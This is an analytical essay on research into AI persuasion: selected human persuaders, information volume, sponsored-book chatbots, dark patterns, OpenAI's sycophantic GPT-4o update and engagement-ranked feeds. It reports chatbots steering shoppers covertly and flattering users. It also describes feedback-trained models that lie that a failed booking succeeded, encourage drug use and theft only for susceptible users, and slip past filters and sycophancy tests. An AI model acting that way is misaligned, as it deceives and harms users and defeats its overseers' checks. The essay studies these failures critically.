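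The listeners were strangers who typed to each other in a paid study. Canvassers usually work face to face, where they can also read tone and expression, and a message from a friend may be more persuasive than one from a stranger. The results show that professional experience of reading people gave no advantage over AI in text, but they don't show that AI is more persuasive than skilled people in general.

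### Choosing persuaders by their results

The selected laypeople came from a tournament that applied blind selection to persuaders instead of messages. In four rounds over three weeks, 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and those who changed opinions most advanced to the next round. The organisers didn't need to know how the winners persuaded people. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, where the 87 who took part moved opinion by 7.2 pp, against 4.7 pp for random laypeople, a gain of 2.5 pp, or 53%.

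But the two groups differed in more than talent. The selected laypeople earned twice the hourly rate, competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and received about £8 per conversation in bonuses. They also had four days' notice of the task and had each practised in about 13 conversations during the tournament. People who stay in a three-week contest are probably also keener than average.

A rough calculation suggests that picking the best persuaders explains only a small part of the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that persuaders' true abilities within a group have a standard deviation of about 0.7 pp. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so even a tournament that picked the top tenth without error would gain only about 1.2 pp.

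If the change in opinion in the real tournament had a standard deviation of 20 points across listeners, an average over 13 conversations has a standard error of 5.5 pp, about eight times the spread in ability. Corrected for the winner's curse, the expected gain from selection falls to about 0.15 pp. For selection to explain the whole 2.5 pp, the spread in ability among the entrants would have to be about 3 pp. That is possible, because a random group's spread may exceed the pooled figure, but extra pay and practice look like the more important causes.

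Human persuaders are generally hard to select by results because one person can hold only a few conversations a day, while a campaign can show one advertisement to thousands of people. An AI system doesn't have this limit, so a developer can test one version in thousands of conversations, compare it precisely with another, and run as many copies of the better one as needed.

### The case for volume of information

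The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and look up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

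Holding the AI to about the same message length and response time as the debaters worked much better. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to zero (95% CI −1.7 to +1.6 pp). Conversations with the restricted AI lasted as many turns as those with the unrestricted one, so the drop wasn't due to shorter conversations.

The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how well understood they felt. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI was no longer significantly more persuasive than people.

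The number of accurate claims a persuader made predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Listeners were also poor at telling accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The evidence that volume aids persuasion is strong, but the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The debaters' results also suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters therefore seem to have persuaded more with each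 claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or by judging what their listener would accept.

Even at human speed, the AI moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points, about 5 points more than random laypeople did. These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that volume explains only part of the AI's lead over ordinary people. The AI could also fit a dozen relevant facts into a few short messages, which most people can't do without preparation.

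Each claim may persuade a little, a long list may make a case look strong, or more claims may give the listener a better chance of hearing the one that matters most to them. The last would be another form of best-of-n, in which the persuader supplies many arguments and the listener selects among them. A persuader who can offer 37 claims would then have less need to know in advance which one will work.

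The human conversations in which persuaders focused on the listener were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. In these conversations, 71% of the total, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, though, so those who relied less on facts may have been less skilled or less well informed.

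Language models tend to use information-heavy arguments even when nobody asks them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations with five models and found appeals to logic in 69% of the models' turns, compared with 23% of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit. People more often appealed to negative emotions or described their own experience.

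### A chatbot that knows what the shopper wants

The strongest case for listening to the individual comes from a shopping study. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

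When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. The share rose to 61.2%, 34 percentage points more than with the neutral chatbot, when the chatbot had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored books, so the persuasion made the difference, not the chat format. All five models tested had similar effects.

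Only 22% of shoppers who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Warning people in advance and labelling the sponsored books reduced the share who chose one to 55.5%, not a significant drop. When instructed to hide its intentions, the chatbot still got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book.

The effect of 34 percentage points is far larger than any in the political experiments, and knowledge of the shopper probably contributed. People told the chatbot what they liked to read, and it linked sponsored books to those tastes much more often than it linked other books to them. Shoppers were also more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this personalisation. A fixed advertisement can't adapt to what a shopper has just typed. Because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, the chatbot often had to make a case for a book that wasn't an obvious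 match. A real advertiser could do better by promoting books that already suited the customer.

But the two tactics most strongly associated with success required no knowledge of the shopper. The chatbot added caveats to its descriptions of the other books, or described them in flat, unappealing terms. It could do this because it controlled nearly everything the shopper read about the alternatives, whereas a political persuader competes with news, friends and opponents. Salvi and colleagues didn't assign these tactics at random, so the associations may partly reflect which shoppers were easier to steer.

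The stakes were also low. In every condition, more than 60% of people preferred a $1 bonus to the book they had chosen. Changing someone's choice between two unfamiliar novels is much easier than changing their view on immigration. The experiment had no chatbot that promoted books without knowing the shopper's tastes, so it can't show how much of the 34 pp came from understanding the shopper.

### Whether fluent argument is a form of intelligence

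The AI persuaders in these experiments asked few questions, but they found dozens of relevant facts, arranged them into an argument and answered objections within a second. These abilities would count as intelligence in a person, and an A/B test has none of them. If harmful persuasion in conversation depends on them, it requires intelligence, but mostly general knowledge of the subject and of how people argue.

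Responding to what someone has just said is a form of audience modelling, as in the earlier mortgage example, but it is much less demanding than the modelling the rational bot required. Human listeners make it easier still by volunteering what they care about, and a chatbot can use such a remark in its reply without retaining it for the next message.

How much this responsiveness adds is uncertain. The earlier finding that conversation persuades about 40–50% more than a written message seems to suggest that responsiveness helps, but a conversation also takes longer and can deliver more claims. A better test would give some people a conversation with an AI and show others the messages it had written to a different listener on the same issue. Both groups would read similar amounts of information, but only the first would get answers to their own objections. None of these experiments made that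 comparison.

Planning around the individual may also matter more with listeners who examine arguments carefully. Moore and colleagues suggest that humans might beat a model like o3 at persuading such people, because they are harder to win over with a general-purpose case. They haven't tested this, and the elite debaters' failure to beat the AI gives some reason to doubt it.

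## Harmful tactics found by optimising on feedback

In most of those experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. Harmful tactics can also appear when nobody asks for them, because a test or training process keeps whatever scores well, and flattery or lies may score well. Very few such cases have good evidence on all four things needed to judge them: who or what produced the variants, which signal was used to choose among them, whether anyone intended the harmful tactic, and how it affected people.

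### Sign-up pages and campaign emails

A dark pattern is a design that gets people to do something they would probably refuse if the choice were plain, such as a subscription page that makes it tedious to say no. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested such designs on a representative sample of American consumers. They told all participants that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and varied what each group had to do to decline it. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them and explained the deception afterwards.

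In the control group, 11% of people accepted the plan. Mild dark patterns raised this to 26% and aggressive ones to 42%, according to slides on the experiment published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022). Some people quit the survey partway through, and counting them as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%. The drop from 42% to 37% implies that about 12% of the people who saw the aggressive design quit. A company that counted only sign-ups among those who finished would miss these departures.

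Gains of 15 and 31 percentage points are far larger than any in the tests of political ads. They probably involved very little persuasion, because a person's opinion of identity theft protection doesn't matter much if they press the wrong button or give up looking for the right one.

Small tests are also enough to detect differences this large. If a company showed the plain page and the mildly manipulative one to 100 people each and kept whichever got more sign-ups, it would choose the manipulative page more than 99% of the time. Finding the better of two similar fundraising emails, by comparison, can take tens of thousands of people.

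But Luguri and Strahilevitz wrote these designs themselves and intended them to be manipulative. Their experiment shows that a company selecting on sign-ups would keep a dark pattern once it had one, but not how real companies got theirs. Those companies may have found them through testing, copied them from a competitor or designed them deliberately.

The same uncertainty applies to campaign emails. For *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, Mathur, Wang and colleagues collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations during the 2020 US election cycle. They looked for six tactics that push people to open an email, and classed three as actively deceptive. One example, quoted in MediaPost's *Political Email Campaigns Use 'Devious' Fundraising Tactics, Princeton Study Finds*, is a "From:" line formatted to look like part of an ongoing conversation.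 GESIS's *New research project reveals manipulative practices in political emails* reports that in an earlier version of the study, which covered about 100,000 emails, most used at least one of the six tactics.

A/B testing is a plausible origin for these deceptive tactics, but nobody has demonstrated it. A fake reply is meant to get the recipient to open the email, so a campaign that selected on open rates would probably keep it. However, the emails show only what campaigns sent, and a consultant who has seen a rival's fake reply can copy it without testing anything. The evidence is better for the Obama campaign's ugly formatting, because the staff described the tests that favoured it.

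However these tactics originated, somebody must have known that a fake reply was fake. The campaign may have learned through selection that the trick worked, but people wrote and approved it. The emails also don't show how many recipients the tactics fooled, or whether those people gave more money.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The evidence is much better for an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. It flattered users absurdly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice.

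OpenAI used user approval both to train the update and to test it. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. After training, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version.

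*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds some detail. Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful for A/B testing. The winner, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. Neither account gives the size of these gains.

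The flattery probably came from the training, not the A/B test. Choosing among a handful of finished candidates can raise a score only modestly, while training adjusts the model after rating a very large number of responses. The A/B test could have exposed the problem, but its results counted in the update's favour. Like the training, it was flawed because it relied on what users liked at the time.

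Nobody seems to have wanted a flattering chatbot. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Some staff noticed the problem before the release, but the two accounts differ on how clearly they said so. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees recalled a Slack channel set up to discuss this. OpenAI released HH anyway because its metrics were good.

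Expert judgement did better here than in the forecasting studies, where political professionals could barely predict which messages would persuade. OpenAI's testers had the different task of judging whether the chatbot's behaviour was good for users, which no metric covered. They didn't have to guess what users would like, because the A/B test was an adequate measure of that.

HH was fully available for only a few days, but the late-March version that OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, more or less acknowledged. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

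These alarming cases don't measure the effect of flattery. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so some would have had a crisis in any given month whatever it wrote. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. That estimate has no comparison group, and OpenAI made it after releasing GPT-5, a less flattering model. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

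An A/B test on a small group is also a bad way to find rare, severe harms. Suppose a new version caused a crisis in one user out of 100,000. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 8,000 people, but a test on 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance of including none of them. Even if it included one, the case could easily look like a success in the metrics, since a person who believes the chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe may give it a thumbs up and return every day.

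In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. It later added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please users. Some people found GPT-5 cold when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and OpenAI brought the old model back for paying subscribers before retiring it from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

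The courts must now consider whether OpenAI was merely careless. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026. Eight states sued in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. These are allegations, and the published accounts fit a less deliberate explanation, in which OpenAI trained the model to win users' approval, which made it flattering, and released it despite a warning.

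### Models trained on simulated approval

OpenAI's update mixed many changes, so it can't show the effect of user approval alone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolated that effect, but with simulated users. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers retrained Llama on those ratings after each round.

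Harmful tactics appeared within a few rounds. Simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal approved of replies that supported them, so the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and theft. In another task, a ticket-booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. It also learned to agree with any political opinion, however extreme. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

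The researchers did not ask the chatbot for any particular lie, but they designed simulated users who would reward one. In some conversations, users who took harmful advice always had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show how training on this kind of approval changes a chatbot's behaviour. Because they involved no real users, they can't show how often people give such approval, and they didn't measure the chatbot's effect on anyone.

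In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from cues in what it had read about them, encouraged their harmful plans, and gave everyone else good advice. This is the study's most important result for comparing selection with audience modelling.

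Selecting a single message for everybody would almost never favour a harmful reply that only 2% of users reward. Suppose the reply raises approval by g among that 2% and lowers it by l among the other 98%. As a fixed message, it beats the sensible reply only if 0.02g is more than 0.98l, so g has to be more than 49 times l. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart gives the harmful reply only to people who reward it, so it gains approval whenever g is above zero. The feedback was enough to turn the model's general ability to read text into a crude form of audience modelling, without anyone giving it a theory of vulnerable people.

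Harm directed at so few people is hard to detect. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A company that adds a general sycophancy test to its checks, as OpenAI promised to, might therefore miss a model that flatters only the people most likely to be harmed by flattery.

Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some tasks. In the booking task it stopped the outright lies, but the chatbot learned to avoid bad ratings in a way the filter didn't recognise, by talking users out of the trip. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go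 to New York in such weather.

The model could also write out its reasoning before replying, and in that reasoning it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't reliably reflect how a model reaches an answer, so it is weak evidence for or against anything like intent.

### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models competing for customers, voters or readers. They used two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Each wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 personas, who chose the better message in each pair. The simplest training method taught the model to imitate the winners. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the personas'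 thoughts on both messages.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or misleading content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| Task and type of false content | Model | Win rate of the trained version | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
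| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou's abstract presents the results more dramatically, reporting that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Those figures are for the Qwen model on social media, where the share of false posts rose by about 3 percentage points from a very low base. With the same training, the Llama model's posts became more accurate. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another. For instance, the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation is from Qwen, whose gain in that run was 2.4 points.

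Some of the increases may be due to chance. Each test set had 1,024 items, so if each model wrote one message per item, Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which chance can't plausibly explain. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose only from about 23 to 27. Neither of the two increases in election disinformation would be convincing alone. Counting the other two measures, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, which is more convincing.

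False content can explain only a small part of the gains. Even if every additional false post by Qwen had been certain to win its contest instead of having an even chance, the extra 3.1% of posts would have added only about 1.6 points to the win rate, out of a gain of 7.5. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 points out of 5.9. Some of the falsehoods are also unlikely to have persuaded anyone. In one post about a bombing, the trained model gave the death toll as 80, while the news article said at least 78. As with the persuasive political chatbots, inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of the training than the cause of the gains.

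The models made false claims even though El and Zou had told them to be truthful. The audience personas picked between two pitches without seeing the product description, so they had no way to penalise a lie such as an invented feature.

The two training methods also allow a small comparison between selection and audience modelling. Imitating winners gave an average gain of 3.3 points in the election task and 4.1 on social media. Learning to predict the audience's thoughts as well raised these gains to 4.0 and 5.0, about a fifth more in each case, but made almost no difference in sales. The audience was one language model playing 20 characters, so its thoughts may be easier to predict than those of real people.

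El and Zou tested one result on people by showing them pairs of product descriptions by the Llama model and asking which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. For sales pitches, the gain carried over to people's stated preferences, but the study didn't measure purchases or test whether the false claims misled people.

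### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media platforms use feedback from real audiences on a far larger scale. Their users write the posts, and an algorithm selects which ones each person sees. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for every post, such as whether a particular user would reply to it or linger on it for two minutes. This was audience modelling rather than blind selection because the algorithm made a separate prediction for each user.

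Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured what this ranking did to the feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, and asked the person about all of the tweets in random order. This comparison separates the algorithm's effect from people's choices of whom to follow.

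The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political tweets alone. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about the opposing political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

People preferred the algorithm's selection only very slightly overall (0.06 standard deviations), and they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18). Yet in Twitter's own A/B tests, ranking by engagement had made people spend more time on the platform. The algorithm was increasing engagement as intended, but nothing suggests that Twitter wanted angrier politics.

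Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets by whether each person had said they wanted to see more tweets like those. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but they were less hostile mainly because they left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Selecting on survey answers therefore brings a different problem, because people may see less of what their opponents think.

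A reaction to a single tweet may not last. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election campaign changed people's feeds for longer periods and tested for lasting effects. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, Guess and co-authors (2023) measured hostility between political camps from two weeks to three months after the start of one experiment and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms. A companion experiment found that reshared posts spread political news but did not detectably change beliefs or opinions.

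Both sets of findings can be right. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after each tweet, whereas the Meta experiments measured general attitudes, which people form over years and from many other sources. A slightly angrier feed may cause only brief irritation. The Meta experiments' failure to find an effect also doesn't rule out a small one.

The Meta experiments can't measure any harm that ranking causes by changing what people post, because they changed the feeds of only some users. If politicians and journalists have learned that angry posts spread further, both the ranked and the chronological feeds will contain those posts. Measuring this effect would require changing the ranking for a whole community and waiting for people to adapt.

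### Strong persuasion, wide reach or a bad signal

Strong persuasion explains few of these cases. The dark patterns had by far the largest measured effect, and they worked by obstructing a choice. The Twitter algorithm had a small effect on feelings, and similar rankings on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable lasting effect on attitudes. The exception may be the people who came to believe, after weeks of conversation, that ChatGPT had put them in touch with spirits or shown them that they were living in a simulation. Their beliefs changed enormously, but reporters found them because their cases were extreme, and no experiment could ethically try to reproduce such changes.

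Repetition may matter more than the strength of any one reply. A single compliment from a chatbot is harmless to most people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who returned daily for many hours, and a chatbot that agreed with them each time could have gradually replaced the friends who would have objected. This is a guess, because no study here has measured how the effect builds up. The experiments on political conversations lasted only minutes, so they are a poor guide to months of use.

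A small risk per person can harm many people when a message reaches a large audience. But reach multiplies the effects of good messages as well as bad ones, so it can't explain why optimisation selected flattery or anger.

The evidence against the signal is stronger, because changing the signal changes the outcome even when everything else stays the same. Milli and colleagues used the same tweets and the same readers, and produced a calmer feed by ranking the tweets on a different answer from those readers. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the same model gave good advice to simulated users who rewarded good advice and harmful advice to those who rewarded harmful advice. OpenAI traced the flattery to the weight it had put on user approval. In each case the signal measured an immediate reaction and missed something more important, just as clicks may not show whether a message changed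 anyone's mind.

These tactics did not require an especially intelligent persuader. Models with as few as 8 billion parameters produced the simulated harms, and a dark pattern needs no model. But intelligence affected who was harmed. A manipulative sign-up page treats every visitor alike, so complaints or a routine check can expose it, whereas even a small language model could learn to give its worst advice only to the one user in fifty who would welcome it.
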